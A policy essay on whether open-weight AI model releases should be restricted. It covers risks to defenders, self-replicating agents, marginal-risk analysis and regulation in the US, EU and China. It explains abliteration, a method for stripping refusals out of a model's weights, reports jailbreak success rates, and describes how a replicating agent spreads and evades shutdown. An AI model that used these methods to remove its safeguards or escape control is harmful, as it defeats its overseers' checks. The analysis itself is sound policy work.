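Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that attackers already use agents that ignore all restrictions, so defenders need the same abilities. He told Forlini that open-source AI is the fastest way to give them to everyone, "not just the biggest companies", and argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. Z.ai makes a similar case for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company plans an "Open Source Shield" programme to check selected open-source projects and give defenders access to its models.

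Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated. According to The Next Web, he argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, and that the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities.

Both have a stake in the dispute, since Delangue's business depends on open models and SaferAI exists to reduce AI risks. They also seem to have different defenders in mind. Hugging Face has engineers who can install a large model during an emergency. A hospital may have to wait for a supplier to fix its equipment, and a model that finds the flaw sooner doesn't shorten that wait.

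Papadatos's argument seems stronger for the months just after a large jump in ability. Vetted defenders can already get the new ability through access programmes for closed models, so publishing similar weights mainly helps the defenders whom those programmes leave out. Attackers gain more, because they get a model that no one monitors. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, adds that criminals could use private agents at many stages of an attack beyond finding flaws, from breaking in to extending their access.

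Delangue's argument gets stronger the more defenders the programmes exclude. Glasswing started with about 50 organisations, while millions of companies and volunteer projects maintain software or run networks. Defenders also have little reason not to use an open-weight model once attackers have it.

The record of real attacks doesn't yet show how much time defenders have. *GLM-5.3*, an article on the Donweb blog, reports Lambert's point that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This counts somewhat against the most alarming predictions. But victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face couldn't until OpenAI came forward, and no company would come forward if a criminal had run downloaded weights.

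### What would defenders prepare against self-replicating agents?

AISI warns that its results cover only hacking, so the gap for replication may not be four to seven months. Defenders would also need to prepare differently for replication. Patching software makes it harder for an agent to break into new machines, but it doesn't stop the agent from renting them or help anyone find copies that are already running.

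Defenders can keep the number of copies from growing without stopping every one, as long as each copy makes no more than one other on average. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in one in three attempts. At that rate, a copy that can try six machines before someone stops it makes two more on average. Defenders could reverse the growth by stopping each copy before its third attempt, or by fixing enough weaknesses that fewer than one in six attempts succeed.

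Defenders would need to act quickly. If the number of copies doubled every three days, which would fit Zhou and Freeman's estimate for household devices, one copy would become about a thousand in a month.

Much of the work would fall to companies that rent out AI chips. They could check who their customers are, look for machines that have started to scan the internet, and agree on how to report and switch off suspected copies. Owners of private servers would have to check their own machines, and many household users wouldn't know to look. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2*, the agent that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived environments, and its control channel kept moving between public services. Stopping a similar agent that had spread widely would require several companies to cooperate within hours.

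Cloud companies could prepare by letting a strong closed agent try to spread through an isolated network, recording the traces it leaves, and testing whether their own staff notice. A few months would be enough for several such exercises. But the incentives are weaker than for ordinary security. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, it protects its own users and can send them the fix itself. A cloud company that pays to detect replicating agents mostly protects other people, and the agents can move to a competitor that doesn't check. Unless a government or an industry group makes someone responsible, defenders could fail to use the months before open-weight models catch up.

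## Should publication be restricted as capabilities grow?

Few prominent participants in the 2026 debate want to ban open-weight models altogether. The disagreement is over whether developers should keep the most dangerous models private, and who must prove what before a developer releases the weights. The gap between open and closed models matters because a model that trails the frontier can look harmless or dangerous depending on which models people compare it with.

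### What companies and campaigners want

The dispute became public in July 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a much lower price. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged distillation. Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 22 other companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

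The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose "premature restrictions" and want any protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August.

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States does and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public, because the most dangerous model may be one a government trains in secret.

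Amodei's secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks these risks may be higher with open-weight models. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes.

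Amodei asks instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The first two would lengthen the lag without restricting publication, but mandatory testing could restrict it. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but a test that never stopped a release would achieve little, so his proposal probably means holding back some models while leaving open weights legal in general.

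Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted in The Next Web, states the rule more bluntly, saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Amodei takes a similar view and calls open-weight models without such capabilities "a public good". Both differ from the letter's signatories mainly on timing. Waiting for demonstrated harm works for most products because the maker can recall them, but a published model stays in circulation even after it has caused harm. Testing before release avoids this problem but will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no damage.

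Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic's closed models compete with cheaper open ones. Nvidia sells the chips that run downloaded models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out those chips, and Hugging Face hosts the model files. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

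Google's and OpenAI's positions are harder to determine, since both sell closed models but signed the letter. OpenAI signed within days of that Axios report. The letter doesn't commit its signatories to publishing anything, so a signature is weak evidence of what either company would do with its best model.

### The case for restriction

The most basic argument for restriction is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back a published one. Withholding is therefore safer when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is.

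The best reply is that delay also causes permanent losses, because better models soon overtake one that stays private, and nobody can recover the lost months of use. A model can also become less useful to attackers, and so less dangerous, as defenders repair the flaws it can find.

The gap partly supports this reply. An open-weight model that trails by six months has abilities that people have already seen in closed models, so it should surprise them less. But they saw those abilities in models with filters and monitoring, and someone may train the open-weight model further.

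The reply is much weaker for biology, where a lead of a few months would hardly help. Amodei worries that capable models could help attackers quickly make pandemic viruses from widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case.

A related argument is that an open-weight model's safeguards only have to be removed once. One person can remove them and share the result with everybody, whereas each new criminal using a closed model has to open an account and get past the developer's filters. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly trained to lack safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of modified versions of a single release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which may be among those 7,000. These counts show how easy such models are to get,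 but they don't measure how much harm people do with them.

Supporters of publication reply that one release also helps every future defender. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it said, "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" (quoted by Axios). Whether defenders gain as much as attackers depends on how quickly they can act on what the model finds.

The third argument is that users can avoid a model's safeguards once they have its weights. Filters stay on the developer's servers, and users can remove trained refusals with a method called abliteration. In many models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. A user finds this direction by comparing the activity on harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it. A pilot study of terrorist misuse from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found almost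 no guardrails left on abliterated models.

Closed models' safeguards also fail, and the letter's signatories point out that outsiders may not be able to detect these failures. This is a good reason not to assume that every closed model is safe. Closed models still have an advantage over open ones, because their developers can repair the safeguards when they fail.

### What restriction would cost

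The letter's signatories say open weights let an organisation use a cheap, specialised model for most work and pay for a frontier model only when a problem requires one. This is plausible, but it suggests that most of the savings come from models well below the frontier. If so, a rule that held back only the most dangerous models would sacrifice a small part of those savings.

Privacy is harder to replace, because using a hosted model means sending data to someone else. Hugging Face avoided this by using GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company. But an older open-weight model may be good enough for much private work, such as handling patient records.

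Independent safety research also needs weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from an American developer, notes that researchers had to study open models directly to learn how shallow refusals are. That discovery also made abliteration possible. Developers of closed models also retire old ones, so experiments on them can't be repeated. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that some questions require the training data too, such as how biases in the data affect the model.

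Developers could give selected researchers private access to the weights. This would preserve much of the research, but developers may leave out the researchers who are most critical of them.

The remaining argument against restriction is that it could concentrate power. The developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas other people can retrain an open model to follow different rules. If most applications depend on a few closed models, a flaw in one can also make many applications fail at once. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that controls on advanced models could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Open weights only partly prevent this, because a few companies would still supply the chips, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

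An open-weight model puts pressure on closed developers only if it is good enough for customers to switch to it. As open models approach closed ones in capability, they compete more strongly but also become more dangerous. Restricting only the most capable open models would keep most of the savings and much of the research that open models make possible, but it would remove the ones that compete hardest with closed models.

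### Would a ban in one country achieve much?

Opponents of restriction often argue that a national ban is futile because developers elsewhere will keep publishing. Transformer gives the example of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

The effect of restricting publication depends on which country does it. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model on Raschka's general index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. Attackers could still have downloaded it if the United States had forbidden its developers to publish weights all year. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing instead, the best open-weight model would have been the American Ergo, which trailed the frontier by about 177 days, compared with Kimi's 93. A Chinese ban would therefore have widened the gap by about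 twelve weeks. The index measures general ability, so the difference for hacking or replication could be larger or smaller.

A restriction would have to cover both countries to achieve much more than that. Amodei says testing would need to be global, including China, and thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts think Beijing may tighten its own rules as Chinese models approach the frontier. An agreement would be easier to check because very few companies can train frontier models, but each of them would also have more to gain by breaking it.

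The futility argument also supports less than its proponents sometimes claim. It may justify publishing a model no more dangerous than those already available, but not publishing a more dangerous one on the assumption that somebody else would soon do so.

Hedlin draws a different conclusion from Chinese competition. He thinks a US ban would be "a big mistake" and wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Under his plan, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars in advance to developers whose models met performance and safety criteria, and pay only on delivery. Federal agencies would prefer secure open-weight models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Closed developers would sell the right to distill their models to American open-weight companies.

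Hedlin argues that the United States could then share its safety methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. It would also have more credibility in negotiations, because any agreement would bind both countries' open-weight developers.

His plan would probably shorten the lag, especially if it made distillation legal and easy. This would be safe only if developers could remove dangerous skills from the models before publishing them, and nobody has shown how to do that for hacking or autonomy. Safer American models also wouldn't stop a criminal from choosing a less safe one. They would mainly benefit ordinary users, who rarely look for a model without safeguards.

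In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, though their November essay, which announces a new research organisation, doesn't discuss open weights specifically. If they are right, a policy that relies on keeping models away from criminals will eventually fail. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

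The Stimson Center makes the stronger claim that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and attention from securing networks. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic funded a large amount of repair work as part of its restricted release of Mythos Preview, so restricting models and securing networks can support each other. But restricting a model doesn't guarantee that defenders will use the extra time to secure their networks.

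### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 paper offers a way to settle some of these disputes. It asks about marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people can already do without them. The method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
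3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models increase the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the increase, including with new tools.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The group examined seven published analyses of misuse and found that six skipped or only partly completed some of these steps. In its own analysis, the group found that the added risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models made easy to produce, but low for automated searches for software flaws.

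That second verdict is less convincing now. In early 2024, the group knew of no case where criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Because open models lag behind closed ones, that assumption holds in 2026 for organisations with early access to closed models, but many organisations lack that access. Some of the group worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla AI, which had an interest in open models, though the method can also produce results unfavourable to them, as the case of images shows.

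For a model that trails the frontier, the result can depend entirely on the baseline. Suppose an attacker simply uses whichever available model gives the best chance of success. Let *n* be the chance with the new open-weight model, *o* the chance with the best one already published, and *c* the chance with the best closed model if its safeguards were off. If those safeguards stop a share *s* of attacks, the new model adds

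max(0, *n* − max(*o*, *c*(1 − *s*))).

In the test where Kimi K3 completed one network attack in ten and the best closed model completed seven, *n* = 10% and *c* = 70%. We assume for now that earlier open-weight models could complete none, so *o* = 0. If the closed model's safeguards stop 95% of attacks, an attacker who uses it succeeds 3.5% of the time, and publishing the new model adds 6.5 percentage points. If the safeguards stop only half, the attacker succeeds 35% of the time with the closed model, and publishing the new model adds nothing. Publication also adds nothing if an equally good open-weight model is already available.

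If the comparison left out safeguards (*s* = 0), every model that trails the frontier would qualify for release, however dangerous, because *n* would always be smaller than *c*. So being weaker than the best closed model isn't a sufficient reason to publish. Even with safeguards included, the formula slightly understates the risk of open-weight models, because it ignores their low cost and that nobody bans a user who keeps trying.

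The answers can differ widely for a real release such as GLM-5.3. The scores come from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Baseline | Evidence | Risk that GLM-5.3 added |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model, safeguards off | Mythos Preview scored 57%; GLM-5.3 scored 52% with one attempt per task and about 61% with three | little or none |
| Closed models with strong safeguards | simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of attempts and never past Claude's | large |
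| Open-weight models already published | GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Kimi K3 32% | substantial |

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors can do, which fits the second and third baselines. They tested only Claude as the safeguarded alternative. The jailbreaks that Far.ai found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the increase would look smaller compared with a closed model with weaker safeguards.

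Thinking Machines assessed the risk of releasing Inkling by comparing it with existing open-weight models. It trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, and four outside organisations tested the original. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about gpt-oss. Transformer objects that the baseline for such a comparison changes as new models are released, and that the company made the decision without outside oversight.

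Both companies' conclusions may well be right for those models. But anyone who uses this baseline to judge risks should also use it to judge benefits. A model that adds little danger because similar ones are already available probably also adds little benefit for hospitals and small businesses. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks and so isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

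The framework also leaves out AI takeover, and it needs some adjustment for replication, where a small improvement can decide whether the number of copies grows or shrinks. If each copy can try four machines, raising the success rate from 20% to 30% raises the average number of new copies it makes from 0.8 to 1.2. A developer comparing only the two models' scores might call the ten-point difference immaterial, so the comparison also has to include how many machines an agent could reach and how quickly people would stop it.

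### Thresholds, delays, vetting and smaller models

Between publishing everything and publishing nothing, developers have four main options. The table shows which benefits of open weights each one keeps.

| Option | Private use | Outside study of the weights | Extra time for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only below a capability threshold | of models below it | of models below it | until the developer raises the threshold |
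| Delay the weights | after the delay | after the delay | the length of the delay |
| Hosted access for vetted users | no | only if the developer arranges it | as long as the weights stay private |
| Publish smaller models only | of smaller models | of smaller models | perhaps a few months |

In every case, the extra time ends early if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model.

A threshold is the most direct way to apply Papadatos's rule. The developer removes the model's safeguards, trains it for harmful work and publishes it only if its abilities stay below a set level. This requires evidence that the tests find the model's real limits. GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16 in the Japanese institute's first test and 8.34 after the harness was corrected, so a threshold of 5 points, for example, would have let the model through by mistake. The number of attempts can also change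 the result. If the limit had been Mythos Preview's 57%, GLM-5.3 would have qualified for publication with one attempt per task but not with three.

Thresholds also need evidence that a score corresponds to real harm, and this evidence is scarce because most test networks have no defenders. The threshold should probably differ between dangers. A developer might be able to raise it for hacking as people secure their systems, but is less likely to be able to do so for biology, where defence takes years.

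Delaying release is simpler. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. If an organisation needs twelve months to secure its systems and faces a four-month lag, a two-week delay shortens its exposure from eight months to seven and a half. The delay can still be valuable if the partners find a serious flaw in the model or in widely used software.

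Suppose one more month of delay deprives users of benefits worth *b* and has a probability *d* of preventing harm worth *H*. The delay is worthwhile if *dH* is greater than *b*. If nobody tests the model or repairs software during that month, *d* is close to zero. The useful evidence is therefore how many flaws developers have fixed and what share of users have installed the fixes. It would make more sense to end the delay when most users are protected than on a fixed date.

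Vetted access can be the first stage of a gradual release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety, and investment in society's ability to monitor and respond to misuse. Thinking Machines describes possible stages. Defenders first use the model on the developer's servers, and some may also train it there for their own purposes. Approved researchers study its internal workings, the public gets monitored access, and the developer then releases the weights only if the evidence supports doing so.

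The company sells a service for training hosted models, so it would profit from the middle stages. It says such services capture most of the benefits of openness, which may be true of customisation but not of privacy or independence from the provider. It also admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving a model from one stage to the next.

Vetting works best when approved users don't receive the weights. Meta shared LLaMA 1 with selected researchers in 2023, and the weights soon leaked onto file-sharing networks. To judge a hosted programme, outsiders would need to know how many defenders it turns away, how often approved users misuse the model, and how long approval takes, since approval that takes a month is little help to a hospital under attack.

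Developers could publish only their smaller models, roughly as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This preserves private use and some research, and it reduces risk to the extent that smaller models are less dangerous. Smaller models usually pose less of a hacking risk, though they are improving quickly. But small size makes replication easier, because each copy needs less hardware. A developer following this policy would therefore still have to test the small model on long tasks, including replication.

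## What do governments require now?

As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom all allow developers to publish weights. The EU sets the strictest conditions, but they apply mainly to models trained with a great deal of computing power. China makes developers register some releases, and California requires reports on the largest models. The US federal government and the UK rely on voluntary testing. A small open-weight model that could copy itself would fall outside almost all of these rules.

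### US federal policy

In 2023 President Biden asked for advice on whether the government should restrict published weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, replied in July 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions. According to Longterm Wiki's *NTIA report on open-weight AI models*, the agency instead proposed collecting data and weighing the risks against the benefits before deciding whether to act. This approach works only if the government has the evidence before a dangerous model is released.

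President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open models. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, placed no duties on them, and told federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. As Transformer notes, the US government sees geostrategic value in advanced open-weight models, partly because other countries might otherwise build on Chinese ones.

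In 2026 the White House set up a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk. According to The Next Web, the framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far. CAISI does test open-weight models, as it did GLM-5.2, but by then anyone can download them. The voluntary review therefore leaves out open models, for which a check before release matters most.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the exemption makes no sense, because everyday use of both open and closed models poses foreseeable risks. Amodei also wants the same tests for both. In July he wrote on Anthropic's website that the administration had recently moved towards testing before release, and that some industry proposals would cover the most capable models from any country while exempting less capable ones. These remain proposals,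 and no federal law requires an American developer to test a model before publishing its weights.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls are the main binding power the federal government has used on AI models, and they have mostly exempted open weights. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some advanced models. It broadly excluded weights that a developer had made public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The rule covered only private weights that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Lennart Heim said on the Lawfare podcast that no publicly known model had yet exceeded that threshold.

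The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since people could already download something more capable. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says the Commerce Department doesn't enforce it.

The department was much stricter with two closed models. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a new regulation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

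The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Cody thinks the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether the order was lawful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the department has traditionally controlled the transfer of things such as source code, and treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but never see the weights. The government could reply that users can distill a model from its answers, which makes access partly equivalent to a transfer. That argument seems stronger against a company collecting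 millions of answers than against an ordinary customer.

American export rules generally don't apply to technology that its owner has made freely available to the public. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the rules would probably have stopped applying to them, even though the model would have become harder to control. The exemption has a practical basis, because a licence requirement works only if someone can withhold the technology, and withholding it achieves little once thousands of people have copies.

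Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are one, since a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model and few companies make them. Rented computing is another. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*. Controls on chips and rented computing can delay the next open-weight model, but they can't recall one that has already been released.

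The government could also try to act just before publication by sending an American developer a letter like the one Anthropic received. That would raise a constitutional problem. In the 1990s the government required licences to publish encryption software. A federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* in 1999 that source code was protected speech and the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding precedent.

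Weights are a harder case than source code because programmers can read code but not 753 billion numbers. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. This would probably mean clear criteria, quick decisions and a right to appeal to a court.

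### The proposal to bar Chinese models

In July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, reports suggested that some US officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Tech Policy Press describes the proposed restrictions as retaliation for alleged distillation, which would make them more a trade measure than a safety rule. Lawfare reported that by early September the ideas under discussion included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table".

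The proposal had apparently not become a rule by 4 November, when Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether the government could implement one. The Commerce Department might be able to impose one under its supply-chain rules, which let it prohibit transactions involving technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used those rules to stop sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. A similar order could bind cloud companies and Hugging Face, which would have a lot to lose by violating it.

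### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important binding American law on frontier models. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before making such a model available, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise their assessments in each report.

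The law treats letting other people copy or modify a model as making it available, so publishing weights counts. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user, if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

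But SB 53 is a disclosure law. A developer that reported a serious risk of replication could still publish the weights, as long as it had followed its own framework and described it honestly. A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but California's governor vetoed it in 2024.

The threshold is also very high. Epoch estimates that training the best-known open-weight models of winter 2025–26 took about a twentieth of that many operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below the threshold too, so they aren't frontier models under California's definition. The state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

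New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

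Both laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to curb state regulation of AI. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it can't repeal them by itself.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act is stricter than anything in the United States. Since August 2025, every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

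The law applies to foreign developers too, and the Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as putting it on the market. A Chinese developer that posts weights on Hugging Face for Europeans to download therefore has legal duties in the EU, though the EU could struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European business.

Open-source models get a partial exemption. If a developer publishes a model's weights and information about its architecture and use under a free and open-source licence, the developer doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. It must still meet the two duties on copyright and training data.

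The licence must be free, and the guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use or impose extra conditions on larger users. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify, but Kimi K3's and GLM-5.3's licences may not, because they set special terms for large companies.

The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk". The developer then has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

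The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of California's, but the open-weight models of winter 2025–26 still reach only roughly half of it. Kimi K3 and other large models from 2026 may well be above it. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include test results, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

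### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The Act's duties for these models are broad, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet them. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. Amazon and Mistral, which both publish weights, were among the first signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

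Signatories must assess four risks for every model in the systemic-risk class: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control almost exactly as DeepSeek's December policy does, and lists self-replication as one possible source. The Act's explanatory text also mentions models "making copies of themselves".

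The Code doesn't forbid developers from publishing weights, but it requires safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and further training, given how the developer plans to release the model. This requirement is hard to meet for published weights, because nobody has yet built safeguards that reliably survive further training. Read strictly, the Code would let a developer publish a model only if it would be acceptably safe with its safeguards removed. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was close to this standard.

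However, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code asks developers to justify their criteria and to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Whether this would stop a release depends on how readily the Commission rejects weak criteria, and the Commission has had enforcement powers for only a few months.

The Code also exempts a signatory from its requirements for protecting a model against theft if a more capable model is already available for download. The abandoned American rule of January 2025 was based on the same reasoning, which works well enough for theft because a thief gains little from stealing the weaker model. But as open-weight models improve, the Code requires less security from other developers.

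People who modify a downloaded model mostly escape the Act's duties for model developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on those duties only if they modify the model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, that threshold is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models took at most about 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of that. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to anyone who used a modified model for an attack.

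### China

China officially wants both open release and control, but it hasn't settled how to balance them. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading this as unconditional support, because Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. A Chinese regulation on generative AI also commits the state to emphasizing development and security equally.

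Webster argues that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, so officials evidently didn't regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That seems right, though it doesn't show that they tested those models thoroughly. He doubts that fear of political dissent would lead to a crackdown, because China already monitors its internet closely and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds.

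In October, two months after Webster wrote, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The list is still a draft, and comments closed on 15 November. But effective immediately and until the final list comes into force, companies have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

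The duty evidently covers publishing weights. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The registration isn't a safety test. In its notice, the ministry asks mainly for details of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. These questions suit a contract between two companies much better than a public download.

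The licensing rules would also be lenient on open release. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the ministry as saying that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could export almost as soon as they applied. The rules would not cover technology that is already public, or the sale of access to a restricted model to foreigners through an API, a website or an app.

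The US Commerce Department's June order treated access to a hosted model as an export. China's draft would do almost the reverse, controlling transfers of the technology but not access to hosted models. The draft is also milder than what Chinese officials had been considering. In July they had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

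Hacking is the exception to this leniency. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. The ministry says it fears that non-state groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure. It isn't clear whether the ban would apply to a general-purpose model like GLM-5.3, which can build exploits but also does ordinary programming. If it did, Z.ai might be unable to publish its next model. A ban on only specialised hacking tools would barely affect open-weight models.

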